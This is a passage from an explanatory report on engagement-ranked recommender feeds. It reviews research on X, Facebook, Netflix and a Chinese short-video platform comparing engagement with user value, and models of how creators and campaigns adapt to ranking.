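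### What it costs users to steer the feed

A user who knows that a feed is optimised for engagement could try to train it by ignoring tempting posts. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener's reflective self decides whether to play a recommendation, and the impulsive self decides how long to listen. People listen to the singer's songs for longer, so an algorithm that maximises engagement will favour those songs.

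Suppose calm music is worth 10 to this user and the singer's songs are worth 8. By refusing a song, the user loses 8 now. If the algorithm then switches to calm music, the user gains 2 on each later recommendation and makes up the loss after four. Counting the refused song, the user has to look at least five recommendations ahead. Shirali's general threshold is r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)), where r(b) is the reward from the better item and r(a) the reward from the tempting one. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the threshold would be ten. Users who don't look that far ahead play whatever the algorithm offers, and their losses keep adding up for as long as they use the algorithm.

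This threshold applies when other users' habits push the algorithm strongly toward the tempting item. People with common tastes can steer the algorithm more easily because similar users have already done some of the steering.

A button for showing disinterest lowers the threshold, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose pressing it reduces the user's utility by 0.5, and the user listens to the singer's songs for twice as long as to calm music. The user can then play about half of the tempting recommendations, because the button already reveals their preference. The upfront loss falls from 8 to 4.5, and the threshold from 5 recommendations to 3.25. X's "not interested" button is one example, and its large negative weight should make each press count for more. However, Shirali assumes that the algorithm correctly interprets users' behaviour and that users know what each item is worth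 to them. Users who don't realise a feed is wasting their time have no reason to press the button.

### How far the comparison with marketing holds

All of these models concern recommenders, which choose from thousands or millions of posts, whereas a marketer might choose among five campaigns. The example with equal amounts of value and noise shows how the number of options affects the gap between engagement and value.

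| Items to choose from | Average score of the top item | Its expected value | Average value of the truly best item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In this case, a larger pool makes the score overstate the winner's value by more, but the winner is also better, so users aren't harmed. A larger pool can harm them when the noise has a thick tail or the relationship between score and value changes at the extremes, because a million posts are far more likely than five campaigns to include an extreme case. A marketer would also probably notice if the winning campaign was a video of a fistfight, whereas nobody at a platform checks each feed before it appears.

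Recommenders also have the advantage of more data. A marketer with five campaigns may never learn that the winner was lucky, whereas a platform can test a change on millions of people, measure small effects within days, and retrain its model as soon as behaviour shifts. This helps users only if the platform measures something closer to their benefit than the proxy. Otherwise, it will just reach maximum engagement faster, which in the moreishness example is the point where the user gets nothing.

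The other big difference is who bears the loss. A brand that overpays an influencer by $120 loses its own money, so it has a reason to find out. Suppose the platform in the moreishness example earns one cent per item from advertising. As p rises from 0 to 0.9, its income per session rises from 5 cents to 14, while the user's net value falls from 10 to 1. The platform has no financial reason to investigate, because the mistake increases its income.

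### Whose target engagement serves

One could therefore argue that engagement serves platforms well, because it is a good proxy for revenue, which a company's managers answer for, even if it is a poor proxy for user benefit. Meta's results fit this view. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 26% from a year earlier, to $64.6 billion, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. The average number of people using at least one of its apps each day rose 3%, to 3.64 billion, so revenue per daily user grew by about 22%. MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reports that both the number of ad impressions and the price of ads went up. These figures make it hard to claim that Meta's way of running its feeds was bad for business that year, but they don't show that engagement ranking caused the growth or that users were worse off.

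The opposing argument is that engagement predicts revenue only in the short run, because unhappy users eventually leave, sue or persuade governments to act. A chart by Besbes and colleagues labels engagement "short term revenue" and user value "long term revenue", but they assume this connection rather than demonstrate it. In August 2026, for example, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. Meta (2026) reported an operating margin of 20% for the quarter that included the settlement, down from 40% a year earlier. Without a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement, the margin would have been about 35%. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge upheld a verdict against both companies in the case of a young woman who says a childhood addiction to their platforms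 damaged her mental health. Meta has appealed, according to AP (2026).

An $18 billion settlement equals only about 26 days of Meta's revenue at that quarter's rate. The cases also concern young people, so they give platforms little reason to worry about an adult who regrets an evening of scrolling.

For adults, the main pressure on a platform is the threat that they will leave, which appears weak in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. The user in the example stays as long as the net value is above zero, so the platform can use up nearly all of the benefit before losing them. If every large platform offers a similar feed, W may also be low, which keeps people even longer. The threat does discourage a platform from going right up to the point at which the user would leave. Moving from 14 items per session to 15 risks losing all 14, so it makes sense only if the platform is more than 93%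 sure that the user will stay. But a platform that stops at 14 still leaves the user with a net value of only 1 out of a possible 10. The growth in Meta's daily users doesn't show whether people are leaving, since new users can outnumber those who quit.

Revenue also depends on advertisers, who want sales. If users scroll for longer but buy no more, advertisers who measure lift should eventually pay less per impression. Advertisers who judge their campaigns by engagement may not notice, in which case their reliance on a faulty proxy helps keep engagement linked to the platform's revenue.

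Kleinberg and colleagues argue that good motives would not be enough, though they do not deny that platforms have mixed motives. A charity running the same feed would also see only what users do. Even a browser plug-in that reordered someone's feed on their behalf would have to favour whatever kept them scrolling, unless it had other information. A company that wants users to benefit could therefore make the same decisions for years as one that wants their money, as long as both looked only at session length.

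Their decisions would diverge once both learned how users were really doing, though the size of the difference depends on the problem. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, a patient platform could give users most of the missing benefit by giving up 0.12% of its engagement, so even a greedy company might agree to it. In the moreishness example, giving users the full benefit would mean cutting sessions from 15 items to 5.

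## Whether engagement-ranked feeds show people what they value

A platform that wants to know how its users are doing can ask them about the posts it shows them. Outside researchers can ask too, and they usually compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, but it doesn't use predicted interactions, so comparing the two feeds gives a fair idea of what those predictions add.

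### Ten ranked tweets and ten recent ones

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user the same questions about every tweet, including what emotions its author expressed, how it made the user feel, and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked how the tweet affected the user's view of the opposing political side.

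The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The last column is a rough translation that assumes the answers follow a bell curve, and 50% there would mean no difference between the feeds.

| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) | Chance that a ranked tweet scores higher than a chronological one |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | 63% |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | 58% |
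| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | 53% |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 | 45% |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | 52% |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 | 45% |

Anger rose the most. Among political tweets, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and the share expressing hostility toward political opponents rose from 38% to 46%.

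Readers still slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but the preference was surprisingly small. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. If time spent were a good measure of value, users should have clearly preferred the ranked tweets, and they should not have liked the ranked political tweets less than those they would have seen without ranking.

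The comparison covers only the top of each feed. Its participants came from a website for paid online tasks and were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Americans in general. The comparison also measures reactions to individual tweets, so it cannot show whether seeing angrier tweets for months changes anyone's attitudes.

### Ranking by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a different feed. They gave each of a user's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was bound to match stated preferences well, because the researchers used the same answers to select the tweets and to evaluate them. More importantly, the selected tweets were happier, less partisan, and less angry, sad and anxious than the ones Twitter's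 algorithm had chosen.

The drawback is that much of the improvement came from removing political opponents' tweets. Twitter's algorithm had raised opponents' share of political tweets from 11% in the chronological feed to 16% in the ranked feed, and users mostly rejected these tweets. The new feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but it did not reduce attacks on the other side.

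In their tests, the researchers removed most of this problem by favouring tweets without hostility when users wanted several tweets equally. The resulting feeds matched users' stated preferences just as well. The narrowing may also have happened partly because each user's pool had so few tweets, half of which came from the engagement algorithm. A platform with thousands of candidates might find polite posts by political opponents that users would be glad to read.

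### Personal values and angry replies

What people want to see at a given moment can differ from what they care about in life. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked about the latter. Their participants were 715 American X users, whose feeds they collected in September and October 2024. The study worked in three steps:

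1. **Measure each person's values.** Participants filled in a survey based on a list of 19 values developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and hedonism.
2. **Measure the values in posts.** A language model trained on people's judgments labelled the values that each post expressed.
3. **Measure what X promotes.** Among posts from accounts a person followed, the researchers estimated whether expressing a given value made a post more likely to appear in the ranked "For You" feed.

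They then used a rank correlation to compare the order in which a person ranked the values with the order in which X promoted them. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a user ranks four values in the order caring, nature, tradition, security, and X promotes them in the order nature, tradition, security, caring. The user's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and X's ranks for the same values are 4, 1, 2, 3. The squared differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 12) ÷ (4 × 15) = −0.2.

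The average correlation between people's values and the values in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The average correlation between people's values and the values X promoted was −0.15. This mismatch is weak, slightly smaller than in the example, where X demotes the user's favourite value but keeps the others in order. It was stronger among Democrats (−0.23) than among Republicans (−0.04). In a second study by the same team, the correlation was still clearly negative among Democrats but slightly positive among Republicans, so the finding that X works against its users' values is reliable only for Democrats.

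The −0.15 may reflect which values X favours in general rather than how well it judges what individual users value. X tended to promote posts about obeying rules, tradition and the security of society, and to demote posts about caring and dependability. These tendencies appear to be averages across all users. If so, someone who ranks caring first would show a mismatch even if they had never interacted with any posts.

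Epstein and colleagues think replies cause X to get its users' values wrong. They recorded which posts participants liked, reposted and replied to over the next 24 hours. For each type of response, they calculated the same kind of correlation between participants' own values and the values in those posts.

| Interaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
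| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted content that matched their values, but their replies had almost no relationship to those values. Stanford University's article about the research, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This claim is too broad, because likes and reposts showed the opposite.

Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a like. If X's predictions match how often people reply and like, and every interaction other than a reply is a like, then for every 100 interactions replies would contribute 6.8 × 27 = 184 and likes 93, so replies would account for about two-thirds of the total. At the tenfold ratio in the August 2026 code, they would still account for about 42%. A user who mostly likes pleasant posts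 but occasionally argues with strangers could therefore get a feed full of posts they are likely to argue with, and their replies would confirm the prediction.

The study does not establish that this loop exists. It was observational: nobody randomly varied how often people replied or how much X counted their replies, so something else could have produced both the replies and the mismatch. For example, X may promote popular posts to everyone, and the posts with the most interactions across the platform also matched Democrats' values less well than Republicans'. The data on replies are also limited, because the analysis used 961 interactions from 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, it included only about 65. Epstein and colleagues call for a larger, causal test.

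X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, replied in a post on X that its algorithm no longer favoured replies, and that the company had known angry replies were causing people to see more of the posts that provoked them. Bier wrote that the previous month X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, and that this had cut "ragebait" roughly tenfold.

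Bier's post supports the explanation better than the study does, because Bier had seen the system from inside and had little reason to invent the problem. The claim that X has fixed the problem is harder to assess. Bier gave no data, and the code X published that August still weighted replies ten times as heavily as likes. Raising the weight for friends could help anyway, because posts that start conversations between friends would push posts that start fights with strangers further down the feed.

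### Accounts that never replied

Another audit from the same autumn suggests that a user's own replies cannot be the whole explanation. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,120 accounts run by an AI model, which played 14 invented characters with different ages, backgrounds and politics. From 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election, each account had four sessions a day in the ranked feed and four in the chronological feed. For every post, the model decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

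Software rated 3.9% of posts in the chronological feed as toxic, compared with about 5.4% in the ranked feed. This is a relative increase of 39.2%, with a wide margin of error from 14.4% to 69.7%. The share of polarising posts, which set social groups against each other, was 32.3% higher in the ranked feed, at about 18.5% compared with 14.0%.

These accounts could not write replies, so X could not have learned from their replies to show them posts to argue with. X may have predicted what they would respond to from the behaviour of similar users, or from the replies other people had left. It may also have treated reading an argument as a sign of interest in arguments.

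For left-leaning characters, the share of toxic posts was 80.3% higher in the ranked feed, while for right-leaning characters it did not differ significantly. This fits Epstein and colleagues' finding, reached with very different methods, that X suited Democrats less well.

Morosini and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The accounts were new, so X had little data on them. The ranked feed includes posts by people the account doesn't follow, so the difference reflects where the posts came from as well as how X ordered them. The audit ran in the weeks after a presidential election, an unusually political time. Software ran the accounts, so the audit measures what X served and cannot show whether a person would have wanted it.

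### Switching the algorithm on and off

Giving people a different feed for several weeks shows how they behave with it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% had switched to the chronological one.

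Switching X users from the chronological feed to the ranked feed raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Of those switched, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching users from the ranked feed to the chronological feed lowered their engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, but this decrease was not statistically significant.

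Switching the algorithm on and switching it off may have different effects because people who tried the ranked feed began following some of the accounts it showed them, and would continue to see those accounts in a chronological feed. This could explain why switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, while switching it off did not move them back. The two groups also differed from the start, since one had already changed the default setting. For engagement, the gap between 0.14 and 0.06 could easily be due to chance, because it is small compared with the uncertainty in the two estimates.

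Posts in the ranked feed were much more popular, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A few very popular posts inflate both averages, so the medians differ proportionally more, at 933 and 40 likes. News organisations accounted for 11% of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 27% in the chronological feed, while entertainment accounts made up 52%, compared with 42%.

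None of this had a detectable effect on people's wellbeing. If the ranked feed had been giving people much more of what they valued, or badly wasting their time, their answers might have shown some sign of it. But questions about life satisfaction could easily have failed to detect a small benefit or harm from a change to one app.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment on Facebook and Instagram, run with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers only tested switching the algorithm off. People given chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there, a clearer drop than Gauthier and colleagues found on X. This may be partly because the X study relied on participants' own reports of their use. As on X, switching the algorithm off had no detectable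 effect on political attitudes.

Guess and colleagues found that Facebook's chronological feed contained less uncivil content than its ranked feed, which fits the results from X. But on both Facebook and Instagram, the chronological feed contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Meta's ranking had evidently been showing people less of this content, whether because of predicted interactions or separate rules about quality. Someone who wants reliable information could reasonably have preferred the ranked feed, even with more uncivil content.

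People use platforms more with ranked feeds, but these experiments cannot show why. An economist might say that users of Facebook's chronological feed left earlier because it was worse, while a critic of engagement ranking might say they left because it didn't hook them. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, either explanation could produce the same drop in time spent.

### What people say and what they click

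Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than surveys, because people give up time to watch a video but can claim to like documentaries without watching any. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not predict what people do, and that participants may give the answers they think researchers want. A person may enjoy political fights but feel that it looks better to say otherwise. The researchers mixed the tweets from both feeds, which made it hard for participants to mark tweets down because the algorithm had chosen them. But a participant who rejected every angry tweet to look good would still have lowered the ranked feed's score.

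Surveys of values raise a different problem, because people may want to read posts that express values they don't share. Someone who values tolerance may want to know what an intolerant politician posted, if only to oppose it. The method of Epstein and colleagues would count that post as a mismatch with the person's values.

The participants didn't seem to notice much of a mismatch. The values they thought X promoted were, on average, weakly but positively correlated with their own. Either X's feeds conflicted with people's values without their knowledge, or the measure leaves out something people get from their feeds.

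Behaviour is ambiguous too. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media spent one minute scrolling through a mock feed of eight posts, responding as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but had not interacted with those sources any more than with low-quality ones. One participant recalled that liking a single conspiracy theory post had once led to many similar posts.

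The study is weaker evidence than it seems that people click on things they don't want, because it defined this gap loosely. Participants had a gap if they interacted with a low-quality post and gave that kind of post no more than one coin. An even split would be 1.25 coins per post, so someone with no strong preference could easily meet this condition. Of 38 otherwise eligible people, 34 did. The researchers excluded the other four because they wanted to interview people about the gap, not measure how common it is.

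Twenty participants then arranged a feed for an imaginary person. Their feeds had more trustworthy sources than a feed ordered by total engagement and were about as politically mixed. Milli and colleagues' users rejected tweets from the other side, but they were judging particular tweets in their own feeds. Kim and colleagues asked people, during a recorded interview, to design a good feed for someone else from posts that the researchers had deliberately balanced. Many people probably want to hear from the other side in principle but dislike most of what it posts, so a platform that ranks by stated preference will produce different feeds depending on which question it asks.

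A larger study, *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026), compared stated interests with ordinary clicks, using six months of records from a mobile news app whose users select the subjects that interest them. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked most was one they had selected. When Park gave each user someone else's selections, the figure was still 62%, since many people select the popular categories.

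The rest of what people read matched their selected categories less well. Park compared each user's selections with their three most-clicked categories, dividing the number of categories in both lists by the number in either. If a user selects politics, sport and technology but mostly clicks on politics, health and business, one category out of five is in both lists, so the overlap is 0.2. The average was 0.23. Among users with at least ten clicks it was 0.31, so some of the mismatch comes from having too few clicks to judge by.

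Park does not treat the mismatch as a failure of the app or its users. About 65% of clicks came from sections that displayed headlines, and where the records allowed a comparison, only 11% of clicks went to articles in that day's personal recommendations. A user who never selected health may still open a story about an epidemic because it is at the top of the page. That click is evidence of interest in that story on that day, but it is a poor reason to show the user mostly health news for a month.

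The evidence so far suggests that engagement is a reasonable guide to people's broad interests but a bad guide to whether they want more of what provokes them. Milli and colleagues do not recommend abandoning engagement. Platforms have far more clicks than survey answers, and even in their data, the algorithm's choices were slightly better than chronological order overall.

### Better recommendations on Netflix

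Stanford University's article on the values study opens with the more pessimistic suggestion that the better an algorithm gets at reading people's behaviour, the less its recommendations reflect what they care about. Epstein and colleagues did not test this, because they did not compare a better algorithm with a worse one. Netflix has made such a comparison, and its results suggest the opposite.

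*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days, from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during that time. Both versions learned from engagement, including plays, viewing time and "thumbs" ratings.

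| Outcome per subscriber | Change with the improved recommender |
|---|---|
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Titles given a thumbs up | +0.57% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter, on the first day | +1.3% |

These effects are small; a person who watches ten hours a week would watch about two minutes more. But the effects come from only two months of routine work on a recommender that Netflix has been improving for two decades.

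The pattern of these increases matters more than their size. The number of different titles rose about three times as much as the hours, so average viewing time per title fell by about 0.8%. Because people found more to watch rather than just staying longer with the same titles, this looks more like what Kleinberg and colleagues call a longer span, where people still want to continue, than greater moreishness. The improved recommender also moved viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. This partly eases the concern raised by Besbes and colleagues that maximising engagement can hide niche items from the people who would love them, although the least popular half of the catalogue gained very little.

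Average quality did not clearly improve. The share of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that got a thumbs up, while the shares watched for at least 15 and 45 minutes showed no detectable change. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays lowered the averages, because if better recommendations persuade someone to watch a second film in an evening, it will often be a little less good than the first. When they tried to correct for this, they could not tell whether the new choices were better or worse than the old ones.

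A slightly worse film can still be worth watching, depending on what the person would otherwise have done. The experiment did not measure that, and nobody asked subscribers whether they were glad to have watched more. Aridor and all his co-authors worked for Netflix. Still, a recommender that had only become better at making it hard for people to stop watching would not obviously lead them to try more titles and give more of them a thumbs up.

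### Why films differ from posts

The results from Netflix and X do not contradict each other, since the Netflix experiment compared two engagement-trained recommenders, while the X studies compared ranked feeds with chronological feeds or with what users said. But engagement is probably a better proxy for value with films than with posts, mainly because people stop watching a film they hate but may reply to a post they hate, which raises its engagement.

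Netflix viewers also choose differently from people reading a feed. They usually see a title and a picture before deciding whether to press play, and they know they may spend the evening watching, so the decision to play is already close to a stated preference. Feed readers see a post before they have decided anything, and it takes a few seconds to read. The platform has recorded their attention by the time they know they would rather not have seen it.

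Netflix and advertising-funded platforms also have different reasons to want engagement. Netflix charges a subscription and treats plays and ratings as signs of whether members will keep paying. A member who regularly regrets the time they spent watching may cancel, even if they watch a lot. An advertising-funded platform earns money from each extra item a user sees, including the ones they regret.

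These differences are a matter of degree. Many social posts are harmless, and Netflix offers TV shows as well as films. The rise in viewing was larger for TV shows, where one episode leads to the next and the viewer has less to decide each time.

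## How campaigns, creators and recommenders change one another

Experiments that compare ranked and chronological feeds take the supply of posts as given, because both feeds draw on whatever people published that week. Over months, ranking can also change what people publish. The process is a loop:

1. The recommender gives some posts more reach than others.
2. Creators and advertisers notice which posts did well and make more like them.
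3. Users respond to the new mix of posts.
4. The system trains on those responses, along with any bought likes or pod comments, and changes its predictions.

Suppose a brand's carousels have a higher engagement rate than its single images, so it publishes more carousels. The recommender then gets more data on who likes them and can better select whom to show the next ones to. If the engagement rate rises, the brand may conclude that its audience increasingly prefers carousels, when part of the rise came from the recommender's improved selection.

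### A campaign to send people to bed

Some of the best evidence on how a campaign can retrain a recommender comes from a campaign meant to reduce engagement. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the campaign's effects in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

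The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. From 29 April to 6 May, when these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a small bonus to the ranking scores of the sleep reminders. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear, and it ended for each user once a reminder had appeared. A treated user therefore got at most one boosted video during the campaign, while a typical feed contains about 400 videos a day.

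The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with a control group of 100,000. About 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the four in five treated users who never received a reminder. If the whole effect came from the people who received a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use nearly doubled.

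The effect outlasted the campaign. Late-night use stayed 3.6–6.9% higher in each of the next eight weeks. Total use was 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks, although in three of those weeks the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. After that, the difference was no longer detectable.

Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". Because of exposure bias, a recommender can keep underestimating someone's interest in celebrities. The researchers also assume a penalty for changing the recommendations, so the system doesn't make small corrections. The bonus made it show a video it would otherwise have left out, and the responses were informative enough to change its estimate.

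Suppose, in their model, that a user's ideal feed is 60% celebrity-related, but the system estimates 20% and changes the feed only if its estimate moves by more than 10 points. Ordinary data might close a fifth of the 40-point gap, which is 8 points, so the feed stays the same. If data from the campaign closes half the gap, the estimate moves by 20 points and the feed changes to 40%. The feed's fit to the user, which the model defines as 1 − (ideal share − actual share)², then rises from 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The user watches more, and keeps doing so after the bonus ends.

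Several checks support parts of this account:

- **People who were never online at night.** Treated users who did not open the app between 1 and 5 a.m. used it no more than similar users in the control group, so the bonus worked only where it was supposed to.
- **Live streams.** Viewing of live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change. This counts against the idea that the celebrities made people fonder of the app in general.
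- **The mix of videos.** Games took up a 3.9% larger share of treated users' recommendations, both during the campaign and afterwards. Sports and anime also gained, while books, cars and current affairs lost. The gains tended to be largest in categories that fans of celebrity videos already saw often.
- **Willingness to watch.** Treated users became more likely to play the videos they were shown in almost every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities.

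Luo and colleagues base their main argument against advertising as an explanation on the last two results. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, people should have become especially keen on celebrity-related videos. Instead, the recommendations shifted toward them. The researchers also argue that the effects of persuasion or novelty would have faded sooner and not changed the mix of categories so systematically.

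The evidence for the mechanism is still weaker than the evidence for the effect. Celebrity entertainment started at just 2% of the feed and gained only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, much less than games. Even if all the changes in the mix occurred among the people who received a reminder because of the bonus, they look small next to a near doubling of late-night use. Most of the increase would have to come from better choices within each category. The researchers infer this improvement from the greater willingness to watch but could not observe it directly.

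Another of their tests is inconclusive. If the explanation is right, the change should be largest for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system would be least certain about them. The estimates follow that pattern, with a 1.7% increase in celebrity recommendations for the middle fifth of users and none for the top fifth, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance.

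The reminders may have worked as intended for some people. Among users who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treated group, though this result is only marginally significant.

Luo and colleagues describe the new recommendations as a better match for users' preferences. But they assume in their model that people watch more because the match is better. Nobody asked the users, some of whom may have just found it harder to stop watching.

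The result also matters to marketers, because platforms routinely boost posts for brands and influencers. A paid boost may change what people see in their feeds after it ends, and some of the benefit may go to other accounts that post similar things. A brand that measures only its own interactions during the campaign would miss both effects.

### A creator with ten hours

Creators respond to rewards more deliberately than a recommender does. Suppose a creator has ten hours to make a video. Each hour spent on quality adds 1 to engagement and 1 to the value viewers get. Each hour spent on bait, such as a misleading title or a staged quarrel, adds 2 to engagement and subtracts 0.5 from that value.

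| Hours on quality | Hours on bait | Engagement | Value to viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 3⅓ | 6⅔ | 16.7 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | −5 |

A creator who wants the most engagement spends all ten hours on bait, which yields an engagement of 20 and leaves viewers worse off by 5. The creator will make this video, the worst in the table for viewers, even if the recommender predicts engagement perfectly and ranks the videos in the right order.

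*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models a platform whose viewers can refuse to watch. In the model, creators choose how much quality and how many tricks to put into a piece of content, and they earn a fixed amount each time the platform recommends it. Both take effort, but tricks raise engagement with less of it. The platform recommends the most engaging item among those that leave the user no worse off than doing something else.

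In the example, this rules out the last row. The creator's best remaining option is the third row, where viewers get exactly nothing. The creator spends some time on quality because it lets them add more bait without driving viewers away. With only three hours, the same creator would spend one on quality and two on bait. The video made with more time therefore contains more of both. Immorlica and colleagues prove that higher-quality content tends to use more tricks in their model, and they also found this correlation in a Twitter dataset from Milli and colleagues.

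Making bait harder to produce can lower quality. Suppose bait that used to take one hour now takes an hour and a half. The creator's best plan is then to spend 2.5 hours on quality and 7.5 on bait, for an engagement of 12.5. Quality falls from 3.3 to 2.5 because there is less bait to make up for, and viewers still get nothing. The creator gives up bait and spends all ten hours on quality only when the same bait takes more than two hours. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing a ranking formula, which makes it easier to exploit, might therefore raise average quality. But higher quality may not benefit viewers, since bait can cancel it out.

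They also prove that, once creators have adapted, ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending items at random, and can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. If even an effortless post is worth a little to viewers, random recommendations preserve that value because creators gain nothing from adding bait, whereas creators competing for engagement can add enough bait to cancel it. The ten-hour example cannot show the loss of engagement because it fixes the creator's total effort, while creators in the model also decide how hard to work.

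The model assumes that users can judge an item before consuming it, which is more true of films than of posts. If people recognize bait only after clicking, creators can go beyond the third row of the table.

### Creators who compete with one another

*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) examines which subjects creators would choose if each wanted as much engagement as possible. It looks for equilibria, in which no creator could get more engagement by changing only their own content.

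They found that creators concentrate on one type of content. Matching an audience more closely increases engagement in two ways, since the platform shows the content more often and people engage with it more when they see it. Suppose one user wants only football and another wants only recipes, and the platform divides showings in proportion to how well each creator's content matches the user. On each subject, the creator faces one rival whose content matches perfectly. If the creator splits their work evenly, each user sees it a third of the time (0.5 ÷ 1.5) and engages half as much, for a total engagement of 2 × ⅓ × ½ = 0.33. If the creator makes only football videos, the football fan sees them half the time and engages fully, for a total of 0.5.

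Creators also spread out to avoid competition. When each user has a single interest, one equilibrium is for creators to divide in proportion to the audience. If 60% of users want football and 40% want recipes, 60 out of 100 creators make football videos and 40 make recipe videos. In simulations with more varied tastes, including some based on film ratings, all creators made content for the most popular taste when the platform served content almost at random. They specialised, and total engagement was higher, when the platform strictly served each user the best match.

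Acharya and colleagues define a user's benefit as their engagement, and their model has no bait. Their seemingly favorable result for engagement ranking therefore cannot show whether users would be better off by any other measure. The model also assumes that creators are rational and can precisely control how the recommender classifies their work. Its most useful finding is that pursuing engagement does not by itself make all creators produce the same thing.

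*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated a population of documents that repeatedly adapted to a ranking. The simulation concerned AI systems that answer questions using web pages, so a language model produced the ranking and there was no user engagement. In each of 20 rounds, the model ranked the documents for each question. Software then identified the five features, such as length or the number of statistics, that best distinguished the top tenth, and a second model rewrote about 29% of the rest to be more like the top tenth. A third model judged quality separately.

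The researchers found that the correlation between a document's quality and its resemblance to the winners fell in all six subject areas, by 0.068 on average, so resemblance became a weaker sign of quality. The largest fall was among general web pages, from 0.202 to 0.095. The documents had not become generally worse, since quality barely changed in several areas and rose for retail products.

Gao and colleagues checked whether rewriting alone was responsible by running the simulation with randomly chosen features as the goal. The correlation rose slightly for retail and debate but fell by 0.036 for news, about a third of the fall in the main simulation. The correlations were weak to begin with, and each subject area had at most 200 documents. The ranking model also stayed the same throughout. A real platform would retrain it, which could either correct the drift or give creators a new target.

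### Rewarded posts and changed posters

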